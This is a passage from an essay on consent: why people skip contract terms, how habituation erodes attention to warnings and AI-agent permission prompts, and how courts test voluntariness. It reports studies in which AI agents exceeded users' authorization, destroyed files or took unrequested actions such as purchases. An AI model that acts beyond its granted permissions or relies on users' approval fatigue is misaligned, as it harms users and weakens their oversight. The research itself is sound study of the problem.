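The benefits of reading the terms are usually small. Suppose a customer buys a program for $49, a typical price among the sellers in Marotta-Wurgler's study. If the licence takes nine minutes to read and she values her time at $20 an hour, reading it costs her $3. If there is a 1% chance that some clause will one day cost her the full $49, her expected loss is 49 cents. Reading therefore costs about six times as much as it could save her on average.

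Even that overstates the case for reading, because it assumes that she could do something about a bad clause. She can't cross it out, and a customer service agent has no power to change it. She could look for another program, but she would have to read its licence too, and it might be no better. Ben-Shahar treats reading as a precaution like any other. It is fair to expect people to read the dosage on a packet of pills, which is short and protects them from serious harm, but unreasonable to expect them to study a long standard contract before buying a cheap product.

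People's beliefs about online contracts fit this explanation fairly well. In Plaut and Bartlett's survey of 182 American undergraduates, about 80% were non-readers. They said the agreements were too long, were all the same and left them no choice but to accept. They also thought that the terms were unimportant or irrelevant to them and that most companies were reputable. Some of these beliefs may be false, but someone who holds them has good reason not to read.

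The calculation depends on the stakes, though. If Ruth has $200,000 in savings, a 1% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $2,000, which would justify many hours of reading. She could also act on what she learned, such as by setting a monthly limit. The reasons for ignoring a software licence are much weaker when someone is handing over her finances. But the two requests may look alike on a screen, and a person who has sensibly ignored hundreds of agreements may ignore the financial one out of habit.

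### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

Some economists and lawyers have argued that it doesn't matter if most people never read the contracts they agree to. According to the informed-minority argument, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out in 1979, a company that can't tell which customers read its contract has to offer them all the same terms. If enough customers compare terms and reject bad ones, the company will do better by offering good terms to everyone, including those who never read. An American appeals court used similar reasoning in 1996, when it enforced a licence that came inside a software box. The judge held that competition between sellers, rather than revision by the courts, protected consumers.

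The argument is sound, but it depends on how many customers read the terms. Bakos and colleagues estimated how many it would take. Suppose a program sells for $50 and costs almost nothing to copy, and the seller could include technical support for $10 per copy. With 1,000 customers, the seller earns $40,000 if it includes support. If it excludes support in the fine print, and two of the 1,000 customers read the terms and leave, it earns $49,900. Including support is more profitable only if more than 200 customers would otherwise leave.

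For a seller to have reason to offer a better term, the share of customers who read and leave must be larger than the term's cost divided by the price. The $10 in the example is 20% of the price, the researchers' rough estimate for a year of support. Schwartz and Wilde's illustration needed a similar share of informed customers, between 20% and 30%. The actual share was 0.1% or 0.2%. On a $50 program, so few readers could only persuade a seller to offer terms that cost it 5 or 10 cents.

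The 20% estimate is based on what companies charge for support, which may be well above what support costs them. But even a big error in the estimate would not close the gap. If Marotta-Wurgler is right that readers buy one-sided software anyway, the argument is weaker still, because it depends on readers refusing to buy it.

People could also learn about bad terms from others, so Bakos and colleagues checked whether shoppers had visited 25 popular websites that review products or report consumer complaints. In 148,552 browsing sessions, three people had looked at anything about licence agreements, and one of them was reading a spoof.

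Publicity can still restrain companies when few people read their terms. Plaut and Bartlett describe how Facebook changed its terms to keep its rights over material that users had deleted. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed until a consumer blog drew attention to the change, after which more than 38,000 people joined a protest group. A company that values its reputation may avoid outrageous terms for fear of such a campaign, and the threat of lawsuits may have a similar effect.

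The lack of readers doesn't prove that the contracts are unfair. In an earlier study of 515 software sellers, Marotta-Wurgler found that sellers who showed their terms only after payment had terms no more one-sided than those who showed them beforehand. This suggests that sellers weren't using late disclosure to hide worse terms. It also means that something other than customers reading the contracts probably kept them tolerable.

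### Would shorter terms help?

If length puts people off reading agreements, shorter ones might help. Plaut and Bartlett tested this on a simulated music website and found that people understood a shorter agreement better. They were also more likely to reject it, which suggests that some people will act on terms once they can understand them.

Putting a short text directly in front of people also helps. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment in which almost 80% of the participants who saw only a link to a privacy policy agreed without opening it. Another group saw the 451-word policy itself and spent nearly a minute on it, enough time to read about half. Displaying a full-length licence achieves much less. At the three sellers in Marotta-Wurgler's study that displayed one, the median shopper spent 65 seconds on the page, and most of that time probably went on typing in a name,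 address or card number.

*Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports the largest tests of better ways to present terms, which the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, ran for the government. In one experiment, 1,812 people pretended to buy a T-shirt and then answered eight questions about the terms of sale. Those who saw only a link to the terms averaged 3.4 correct answers. The average was about 4.3 for those who saw the full terms in a scrolling box, and 4.6 for those who saw four key terms summarized with icons or as questions and answers.

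The summaries helped mostly with the terms they included. People did no worse on the other terms, so the summaries didn't lead them to ignore the rest. But even with the best version, people got more than three out of eight questions wrong, and whoever writes a summary decides which facts customers are likely to learn.

Participants in these experiments had unusually good reasons to pay attention. The researchers told them in advance that they would be asked questions, and paid them about 10 pence for each correct answer. Real customers get no such reward, so a summary that works in the experiment may be less effective on a real website.

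A second experiment, with 1,832 people, tested three messages meant to get more of them to open a privacy policy. Labelling the policy a "5 min read" doubled the share who opened it, from 16% to 33%. Few companies could honestly use that label, since most of the services Obar measured would need one of an hour or more. Of the three messages, the time label produced the largest rise in opening but the smallest rise in scores on a knowledge test. Scores differed between messages even among people who never opened the policy. The researchers could not explain this difference, and it may be due to chance.

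In a third experiment, 1,867 people looked for pet insurance on a fictitious comparison site. Brief explanations that popped up as they filled in each box raised their scores on the privacy policy by 8.9%, and a summary with icons raised them by 6.8%. But a summary that people had to unfold by clicking on seven headings did slightly worse than an ordinary paragraph, though the overall difference could have been chance. Each click probably gave people another chance to skip something. An AI that explained a delegation in expandable menus might have the same problem.

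The icon summary also made people trust the company less and lose interest in its product. The researchers suggest that these people may have understood more clearly that the company could make money from their data. The T-shirt summaries didn't reduce trust in the retailer, so clearer terms don't always drive customers away. But a company whose terms include something customers would dislike has a commercial reason not to explain them well.

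## What happens when people are asked to approve too often?

A customer usually sees a software licence only once, and ignores it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, each time before it opens a file, sends a message or runs a program. These prompts avoid the worst faults of clickwrap licences because they are short, they concern something that is about to happen, and refusing one can stop it. People still approve nearly all of them, often with little thought, partly because there are so many.

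### How attention fades

Suppose Ruth's assistant asks her to approve 50 payments a week, and that one in 500 is a mistake, such as a bill it has already paid. In the first week she compares every request with the bill, and all 50 are correct. So are the next 50. Approving a request lets her get on with her evening, whereas refusing one would give her a problem to sort out. Since checking has never turned up a mistake, she starts to look only at the amount, then only at the name. By the time the first mistake arrives, after ten weeks on average, she is approving requests without reading them.

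Each step is reasonable. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, Ruth needs nearly three hours of checking to find each mistaken payment, and she could probably get the money back anyway. But, as with software licences, the habit of approving without checking may carry over to a request with far more at stake.

Part of this is consent fatigue. Ruth agrees with little thought because the assistant asks too often, and she would probably admit it. Habituation, the weakening of attention to a repeated signal that seldom matters, is less deliberate. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with it. If a new warning seems similar, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the warning itself. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*,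 on Schneier on Security, quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning.

### Security warnings and cookie banners

Vance and colleagues also measured how habituation affects behaviour. They asked students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on the list before they started.

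The 102 students in the analysis rejected 87% of the risky apps at first and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose notice always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose notice kept changing in appearance. The researchers assigned the two designs at random, so boredom with the experiment is a poor explanation for the gap. Attention also recovered somewhat after a day or more without notices, though not enough to prevent the overall decline.

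The students had a light load of fewer than five notices a day, and more than a third of those notices contained a risky permission. People who supervise an AI agent may see far more requests, with a much smaller share of them risky. Vance and colleagues review a 2013 experiment that came closer to those conditions. After a rapid series of dialog boxes, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text had changed.

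The habit can also spread from one kind of request to another. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared about privacy more than most people. They accepted the dialog more readily when it looked more like a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to consent, perhaps because these dialogs looked less like the ones they were used to accepting.

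Cookie banners later had most Europeans answering consent requests every day. The European Union's data protection law took effect in May 2018, and by the middle of that year about 62% of popular websites in the EU displayed a notice about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise and track visitors. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) argues that these notices encouraged a habit of clicking whatever made them go away. Its experiments covered 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. When the site turned off every kind of optional cookie by default, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed them all. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes led many more people to accept.

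Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, used a browser extension to vary the banners people saw as they browsed. When the banners had no manipulative design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. The participants and banners differed from those in Germany, but a gap between less than one in 1,000 and more than half is too large to attribute to how much each group valued privacy. Effort probably explains more of the gap. The most effective manipulative design they tested hid some of the options behind an extra click.

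People may not remember what they chose. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Compared with the control group, students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes, were worse at recalling their choice, and regretted it more often.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, runs commands on a programmer's computer and, in manual mode, asks permission before many of them. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It is hard to tell from that figure alone how carefully they read, because if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97% of them too. Inserting a command that people ought to refuse would test whether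 they are paying attention.

Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, and they worked in an environment that existed only for that study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to the dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

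Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped only six commands that the reviewer would have let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, if 1,000 people each faced one dangerous command, about 120 fewer would stop it after 50 prompts than early in a session.

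The 830 are the larger problem, because they approved the command before the session could tire them. Some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts after years of using other software. Others may not have recognised the command as dangerous, or may not have cared. Whatever their reasons, an agent that asked less often within a session might only return approvals to the early rate of five in six.

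Even the late refusals may overstate how many people noticed the danger. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's prompts for all sorts of reasons. If the testers had the same background rate, about 30 of the 50 people who refused late in the session might have refused whatever the command was. We can't infer from a rejection that someone understood the risk, or from an approval that they accepted it.

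The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. It also described the commands as "clearly dangerous" without listing them in the announcement.

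The comparison by session length is the weakest part. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, or how many testers saw it late. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they could be over-represented among those who had already seen 50. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% would then reflect differences between the testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts. The app-store experiment is better evidence that repetition itself causes a decline, because the researchers followed the same students over time and varied the warnings at random.

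The main finding doesn't depend on that comparison. With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. In a blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks, but readily accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real".

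### Making the prompts stop

Many users switch the prompts off before their attention fades. In Li, Khabra and colleagues' *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The researchers recruited this small group through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, but Anthropic's usage data show a similar pattern. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

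A user who clicks "Always Allow" in a moment of impatience grants a lasting permission. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions of developers using agents and found 291 occasions when an agent went beyond what its user had previously authorized, for instance by working in a different project's folder. If the developers had clicked "Always Allow" the first time each tool came up, they would not have been prompted again on any of the 291 occasions.

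Ruth's request to give the assistant standing authority looks similar, since she was tired of approving payments when she made it. She may want the assistant to run her finances, or she may only want it to stop interrupting her, and those wishes call for different arrangements. A voluntariness check that doesn't distinguish between these wishes could record her tiredness as a considered choice.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 about how they decide. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which may well be an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many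 similar requests. Another would not read any requests with three hours left before a deadline.

Practitioners try to save their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected. This is sensible, but it works only if people notice which requests are risky, and they can't do that once they have stopped reading the prompts. Most of Anthropic's testers apparently failed to notice, although they may have been less experienced or less motivated than the survey respondents.

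Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If Ruth had approved 500 payments in a row, her record would look the same whether she had trusted every payment or stopped reading in the third week, so an assistant could be wrong to infer that she would be happy for it to make the next 500 without asking.

Careless approval can do damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, including cases in which they destroyed personal documents. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to the problem in 105 of these reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision, with a few reports involving both. Some of the failures therefore came from prompts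 that even an attentive user couldn't have judged well. These figures don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely write a public report when nothing goes wrong.

### Plans and single actions

Claude Code's users reject 3% of the single actions they are asked to approve, but 39% of the plans for a whole task that the agent shows them before starting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely.

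People may review an agent's plans more carefully than its individual actions. An agent presents far fewer plans than actions, so people have less chance to get used to approving them. A plan is also easier to judge because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a command may make sense only to an expert who knows what came before it. Timing probably helps as well, since a plan arrives before the work begins, while a permission prompt interrupts it. In slides for a talk on security messages, Vance reports that people disregard messages much less when these don't compete with another task.

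But people also reject plans for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. A programmer may send one back because she prefers another method or forgot to mention something. Refusing takes little effort, since the agent just writes a new plan. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with, or have harder tasks. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but to learn whether they are better at catching danger in them, someone would have to slip a dangerous step into a plan and count how many people stopped it, as Anthropic did with single commands.

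An older experiment suggests that engagement may not be enough. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The researchers varied how much people took part in planning and in carrying out the plan. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors, but it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the agent. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them. In some tasks, people made the plan worse. The agents were weaker than today's, but better models may make misplaced trust harder to avoid, because their mistaken plans will probably be more plausible.

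A person can also approve a good plan and then miss the step that departs from it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

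Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show people more information. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each person one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
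| These details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Habituation is unlikely to explain the 55%, because these volunteers made only 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, and typically took 16 seconds over each. They approved unsafe requests mainly because a short description left out facts they needed. Adding those facts produced most of the improvement. Arranging them around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

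The better prompts took about twice as long to answer, and people found them more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 50 of them would take almost half an hour. If an agent showed one before every routine action, people would get tired and stop reading them, so informative prompts have to be rare. The natural places for them are at the start, when the user approves the plan, and just before the few steps that could do serious or lasting harm.

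Asking for approval only once would be too little. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause by weighing the time a check takes against the time lost if an early error spoils later steps. They tested this schedule with 48 people, and 81% preferred a few checks along the way to a single one at the end. Tasks also took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks. In earlier interviews, one person said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." These results concern convenience and ordinary errors, and they don't show that people would notice a dangerous step at a checkpoint.

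Fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, taking about eight seconds per action, and let through 40% of those that overreached. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 81% of them.

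As a result, the second group saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This may be partly because people with firm objections had already chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when Yan counted every unrequested action, including those the rules had blocked, the share that the second group stopped was still about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Perhaps setting some rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

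Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment were reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Many people also let it buy insurance or read private messages, which is harder to excuse. Participants in every group nevertheless reported a high sense of control. If Ruth says she feels in charge of her assistant because it asks her first, her approvals may still do little to control it.

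## Can questioning someone show that a choice is free?

Good questions can reveal what Ruth knows, but a person can know every relevant fact and still be acting under pressure. Suppose she accurately describes the assistant's new powers, how much she could lose and how she would take those powers back, but her son has said he will stop driving her to hospital appointments unless she agrees. Feinberg treated coercion and ignorance as separate defects in a choice, and questions about her bank account would detect only ignorance.

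Understanding is also easier to test, because the assistant can check the answers. It can compare what Ruth says about her savings with her bank statements. But when it asks whether she is afraid of her son, it has no similar record to check, unless he put his threat in an email.

### Defining and measuring voluntariness

In 2009, Paul Appelbaum, who helped to identify the therapeutic misconception, proposed a model of voluntariness for medical research with Charles Lidz and Robert Klitzman. In this model, a decision is involuntary only if it results from an influence that is external, intentional and illegitimate. Ruth's failing eyesight may leave her little choice about getting help, but nobody intends it as pressure. Her son acts legitimately if he persuades her by pointing out that she missed two bills. But his threat about the hospital makes her choice involuntary if it is the reason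 she agrees.

The model defines what a questioner should look for but includes no method for finding it. Whether an influence was intentional or illegitimate depends on what someone else did and why, which the person consenting may not know. A person skilfully manipulated by a relative may sincerely report that the decision was her own.

*Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized* recommends the model to researchers who work with long-term psychiatric patients. It argues that a signed form is usually necessary but never enough, and that these patients often need to be asked more questions than other people to clarify what they think.

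Researchers can also measure how free people felt. The Decision Making Control Instrument is a nine-item questionnaire about a person's control over a decision, including whether other people controlled it. *Facilitating the Informed Consent Process Using Teleconsent* reports an internal consistency of 0.83 for the questionnaire, which means that people who answer one item in a way that suggests control tend to answer the others similarly, but not that they actually had control.

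The questionnaire's timing limits its use as a safeguard. In *Using technology to increase reach and optimize consent experience*, a genetic research programme gave it to people who had joined within the previous two weeks. A low score could lead someone to withdraw, but it came too late to inform the original decision.

Routine consent usually tests even less. The form states that taking part is voluntary, and the person signs it. About three quarters of the trial participants in Tam and colleagues' review knew that taking part was voluntary, but that doesn't mean they felt able to refuse. In *Challenges regarding informed consent in recruitment to clinical research*, research nurses describe threats to voluntariness, including rushed decisions, the doctor's influence and disagreement within the family. A patient could face all of these and still answer correctly that nobody has to join.

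### Telling people they can refuse

American police can search someone without a warrant or any particular suspicion if the person voluntarily agrees. The Supreme Court doesn't require officers to tell people they can refuse, though many critics want it to. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested whether such a warning would help.

In the first study, an experimenter in a laboratory asked university students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room "to check for some things". Other students only read about the request and predicted what they would do. In a second study, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment.

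| Study | Handed over an unlocked phone | Predicted that they would |
|---|---|---|
| First study, no warning | 97.1% | 27.6% |
| Second study, no warning | 90.4% | 12.2% |
| Second study, told they could refuse | 83.0% | 30.4% |

Compliance was about seven percentage points lower among people who were warned, a difference that was not statistically significant. With just over 50 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a small increase to a fall of about 20 points, so the experiment can't show that warnings are useless. But even with a 20-point fall, about 70% of people would have handed over their phones.

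Among people who received the warning, including those who only imagined the request, 81% knew they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who didn't receive it. Yet among the students who actually faced the request, those who were warned did not report feeling significantly freer to refuse. Sommers and Bohns suggest that the obstacle is social, because refusing someone face to face implies that they are untrustworthy or have asked for something improper. Knowing one's rights doesn't make that less awkward.

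High compliance doesn't prove that people acted against their wishes. The students may have trusted a university laboratory, and the ones who predicted they would refuse may have overestimated how much they would mind. The second study does provide some evidence of pressure, though. Seventeen people who handed over their phones thought a reasonable person would have refused, while only five who refused thought a reasonable person would have complied.

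Real traffic stops show similarly high compliance. In one six-month period in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. In the 1990s, Ohio began requiring that officers, before asking to search, tell drivers they were free to leave. This provided a rough test of a warning. Consent rates did not fall, although other changes over the same years could have hidden an effect. Some drivers said they had assumed the police would search them whatever they answered, and a few had refused and were searched anyway.

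When 99 people were offered a bonus for accurately guessing how many of the Los Angeles drivers had agreed, their average guess, 65%, was too low. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) found a similar gap for searches of bags and in a more representative sample. A judge who reads that an officer asked politely may therefore underestimate how hard it was to say no. Someone who reads a transcript of an assistant's polite questions to Ruth could make the same mistake.

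### The judge's script

A judge who takes a guilty plea has to ask whether the plea is voluntary, whereas a police officer asks only for permission. In the United States, guilty pleas account for almost 98% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions, according to a brief by the Plea Bargaining Institute (2025). Defendants who plead guilty give up their right to a trial, and often their right to appeal.

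According to Criminal Legal News, federal judges have to cover about 16 points with the defendant, including the possible sentence and whether anyone has made promises. In *McCarthy v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court said this questioning was meant to help the judge decide whether the plea is truly voluntary and to produce a complete record of the relevant facts. The court expected a careful record to discourage later challenges, many of which it considered frivolous.

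Many courts use a script to question defendants about their pleas. In North Carolina the questions are on a standard form, and the UNC School of Government's *Plea Agreements* advises the prosecutor to make sure the judge reads each one aloud and gets a spoken answer. Defendants can usually tell which answer will let the hearing continue. The Vermont Judiciary describes a case in which the judge told a defendant that the court would find his plea knowing and voluntary, then asked whether he wanted to say anything first. The judge never directly asked whether anyone had coerced him.

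Such exchanges are a poor test even of understanding. In 2012 Allison Redlich and Alicia Summers published interviews with people who had recently pleaded guilty. Most said they had pleaded knowingly and voluntarily, but their answers to factual questions showed serious gaps in their understanding. *The Ultimate Legal Fiction*, by Redlich, Quas and Bettens, reports newer data showing that most defendants who had just pleaded guilty could not fully define words such as "plea", "right" and "appeal". Requiring a full definition is a demanding standard, since someone can know he has given up his appeal without being able to define the word. But a judge who asks "Do you understand?" and hears "yes" can't tell whether the defendant meets even a modest standard.

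The questions are worse at detecting pressure, partly because the law allows so much of it. Prosecutors may offer a lighter sentence for a plea or threaten a heavier one after a trial, and the government has estimated that such inducements prompt about 75% of federal guilty pleas. An innocent man may plead guilty because he can't risk ten more years in prison, and still truthfully say that nobody has threatened him unlawfully. If he says he feels forced, the judge may reject his plea, and he may lose the offer.

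The Supreme Court has said that a defendant's statements at the plea hearing create a "formidable barrier" to challenging the plea later. It added that the barrier is not always insurmountable, but Criminal Legal News complains that lower courts tend to ignore this.

Sometimes the record helps the defendant. Criminal Legal News also reports that a defendant, McIntosh, told the judge about his medication and said that his mind wasn't right. The judge asked only general questions. A federal appeals court held that these were not enough to establish a knowing and voluntary plea, and that the judge should have followed up. The hearing gave McIntosh a chance to reveal the problem, and the transcript proved that he did.

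### The solicitor's certificate

English courts have long dealt with a problem closer to Ruth's, in which the pressure comes from a relative. A bank lends money to a man's business, and his wife guarantees the debt with her share of their home. The business fails, the bank tries to take the house, and she says her husband pressured or misled her. The bank may have known nothing about it.

In 2001 the House of Lords, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, decided eight appeals about such arrangements. It was then the UK's highest court, and it set out what lenders should do to protect themselves. The lender must write to the wife directly and ask her to choose a solicitor, a lawyer who will advise her. It must also tell her that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that the documents bind her. The solicitor then meets her face to face, without her husband, and covers at least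 these points in plain language:

- what the documents are, and that she could lose her home or go bankrupt
- how serious the risk is, given the size and terms of the loan, the lender's power to change them without asking her, and the couple's other assets
- that she has a choice, and that the decision is hers alone
- whether she wants to go ahead, or would prefer the solicitor to negotiate, for instance for a limit on what she could owe

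This is far more thorough than a form or a yes-or-no script, but it mainly addresses understanding. A lower court had wanted the solicitor to make sure that the wife was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if she was not. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, rejected this as a general rule. He thought the necessary questions would outrage many wives, and that solicitors lacked the skills and information to reach a reliable answer. He called the exercise "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive". A solicitor should withdraw only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging the wife.

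The solicitor therefore certifies that he has explained the documents, not that she is acting freely. The certificate still protects the lender against a later claim that she was pressured. The lender may assume that the solicitor advised her properly, unless it knows or should have realised otherwise. If he advised her badly, she can sue him, but the lender can still enforce its claim on the house. He may also be her husband's solicitor, because the House of Lords thought requiring a separate one would cost too much.

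The appeals showed that the earlier practice could be a mere formality. Mrs Wallace said she had spent three or four minutes at most in the office of the bank's solicitor, signing where he told her to. In Mrs Harris's case, the bank took about nine months to notice that it had no confirmation that she had received independent advice. When it asked, a partner at the law firm said he didn't think anyone had advised her. Lord Hobhouse said that certificates had produced a "fiction of free and informed consent". He supported the new steps because the solicitor would now have to act for the wife and owe her duties.

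For her book *Sexually Transmitted Debt* (1997), the legal scholar Belinda Fehlberg interviewed people in England who had guaranteed a partner's debts. Many had signed out of loyalty, dependence or fear for the relationship, and legal advice, when they received any, seldom changed their decision. Her sample was small and the interviews predate the 2001 ruling, so they can't show how well the stricter steps work. But they suggest that a good explanation may not be enough, because a woman who already knows she could lose the house may still sign if she expects her marriage to end if she refuses.

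### What a yes is worth

An answer to "Is this your own free choice?" is evidence only if people under pressure answer differently from everyone else. Suppose 10 in every 100 people who ask an assistant to take over their finances are acting under pressure. If nine of those 10 say the choice is their own, and so do all of the other 90, then 90 of the 99 people who say yes are free. A yes therefore raises the probability that the choice is free from 90% to about 91%.

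People under pressure often have good reasons to say yes. A defendant wants to keep his deal, and a wife who says no may have to explain to her husband why the loan fell through. The questioner may also prefer a yes. The officer wants to search the car, the bank wants its security, and a judge with a full list of cases has little reason to prolong a hearing that is going smoothly. The questioning can therefore stay shallow even if no one is dishonest.

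A weak check can also do harm, because the answer stays on record. If Ruth tells the assistant that the arrangement was her own idea and later says that her son forced her into it, the company can produce her earlier answer. She could then be worse off than if nobody had asked.

The best defence of these procedures is that some of their steps don't depend on a truthful answer. A private meeting gives a wife a chance to speak without her husband listening. Under the 2001 rules, the lender must also send her solicitor details of the husband's debts, which requires his permission, and the loan can't go ahead if he refuses. A husband who is hiding the state of his business may therefore have to abandon the plan, whatever his wife would have said. This probably deters some abuse, but there is no record of the attempts it prevents. Lord Bingham said the steps would reduce the risk of coercion to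 an acceptable level, but that was his judgment and had not been measured.

The evidence is clearer that the rules help some people when a lender ignores them. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a woman had taken out a £384,000 mortgage with her partner, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it was to pay off his debts. A judge found that he had unduly influenced her. The lower courts still ruled for the bank because they regarded the mortgage as a joint loan, which doesn't normally require the protective steps. The Supreme Court held that the part for his debts was enough to require those steps, and she won because the bank had not taken them. If it had, and a solicitor had certified explaining the loan to her, the mortgage would probably have bound her despite the same pressure from her partner.

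## Does consent without understanding make an outcome seem legitimate?

Suppose the assistant shows Ruth a page about its new powers, and she presses "I understand" without reading it. Six months later, it moves $40,000 of her savings into a fund that collapses. The company behind the assistant has a record of her consent. That record may make Ruth legally responsible for the loss and lead other people to blame her rather than the company. It may also lead her to blame herself and not complain.

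These effects don't always occur together. Ruth might have a good legal claim and never make it, because people often think that something they signed without reading binds them more than it does.

### Legal responsibility

Recorded consent shifts legal responsibility, as with the duty to read and the English solicitor's certificate, but it protects a company less if the company lied. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers explain in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (2019) that a customer can generally cancel a contract that a seller obtained by fraud. Courts often allow this even if the contract states that the seller made no other promises. All 50 American states also have laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, many of which don't require customers to prove that the deception was deliberate.

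In the cases that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers describe, consumers who were misled about a contract's terms were sometimes compensated and sometimes not. A marketing company called Vertrue sold memberships over the phone as "risk-free" and disclosed the charges only in the fine print. It did this for over two decades before it had to pay nearly $30 million to more than 500,000 customers. But in a 2005 case, a loan officer had told borrowers that the penalty for repaying their mortgage early would last two years, when the contract set it at five. A federal appeals court ruled against the borrowers because they could and should have read the contract.

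### Who gets the blame

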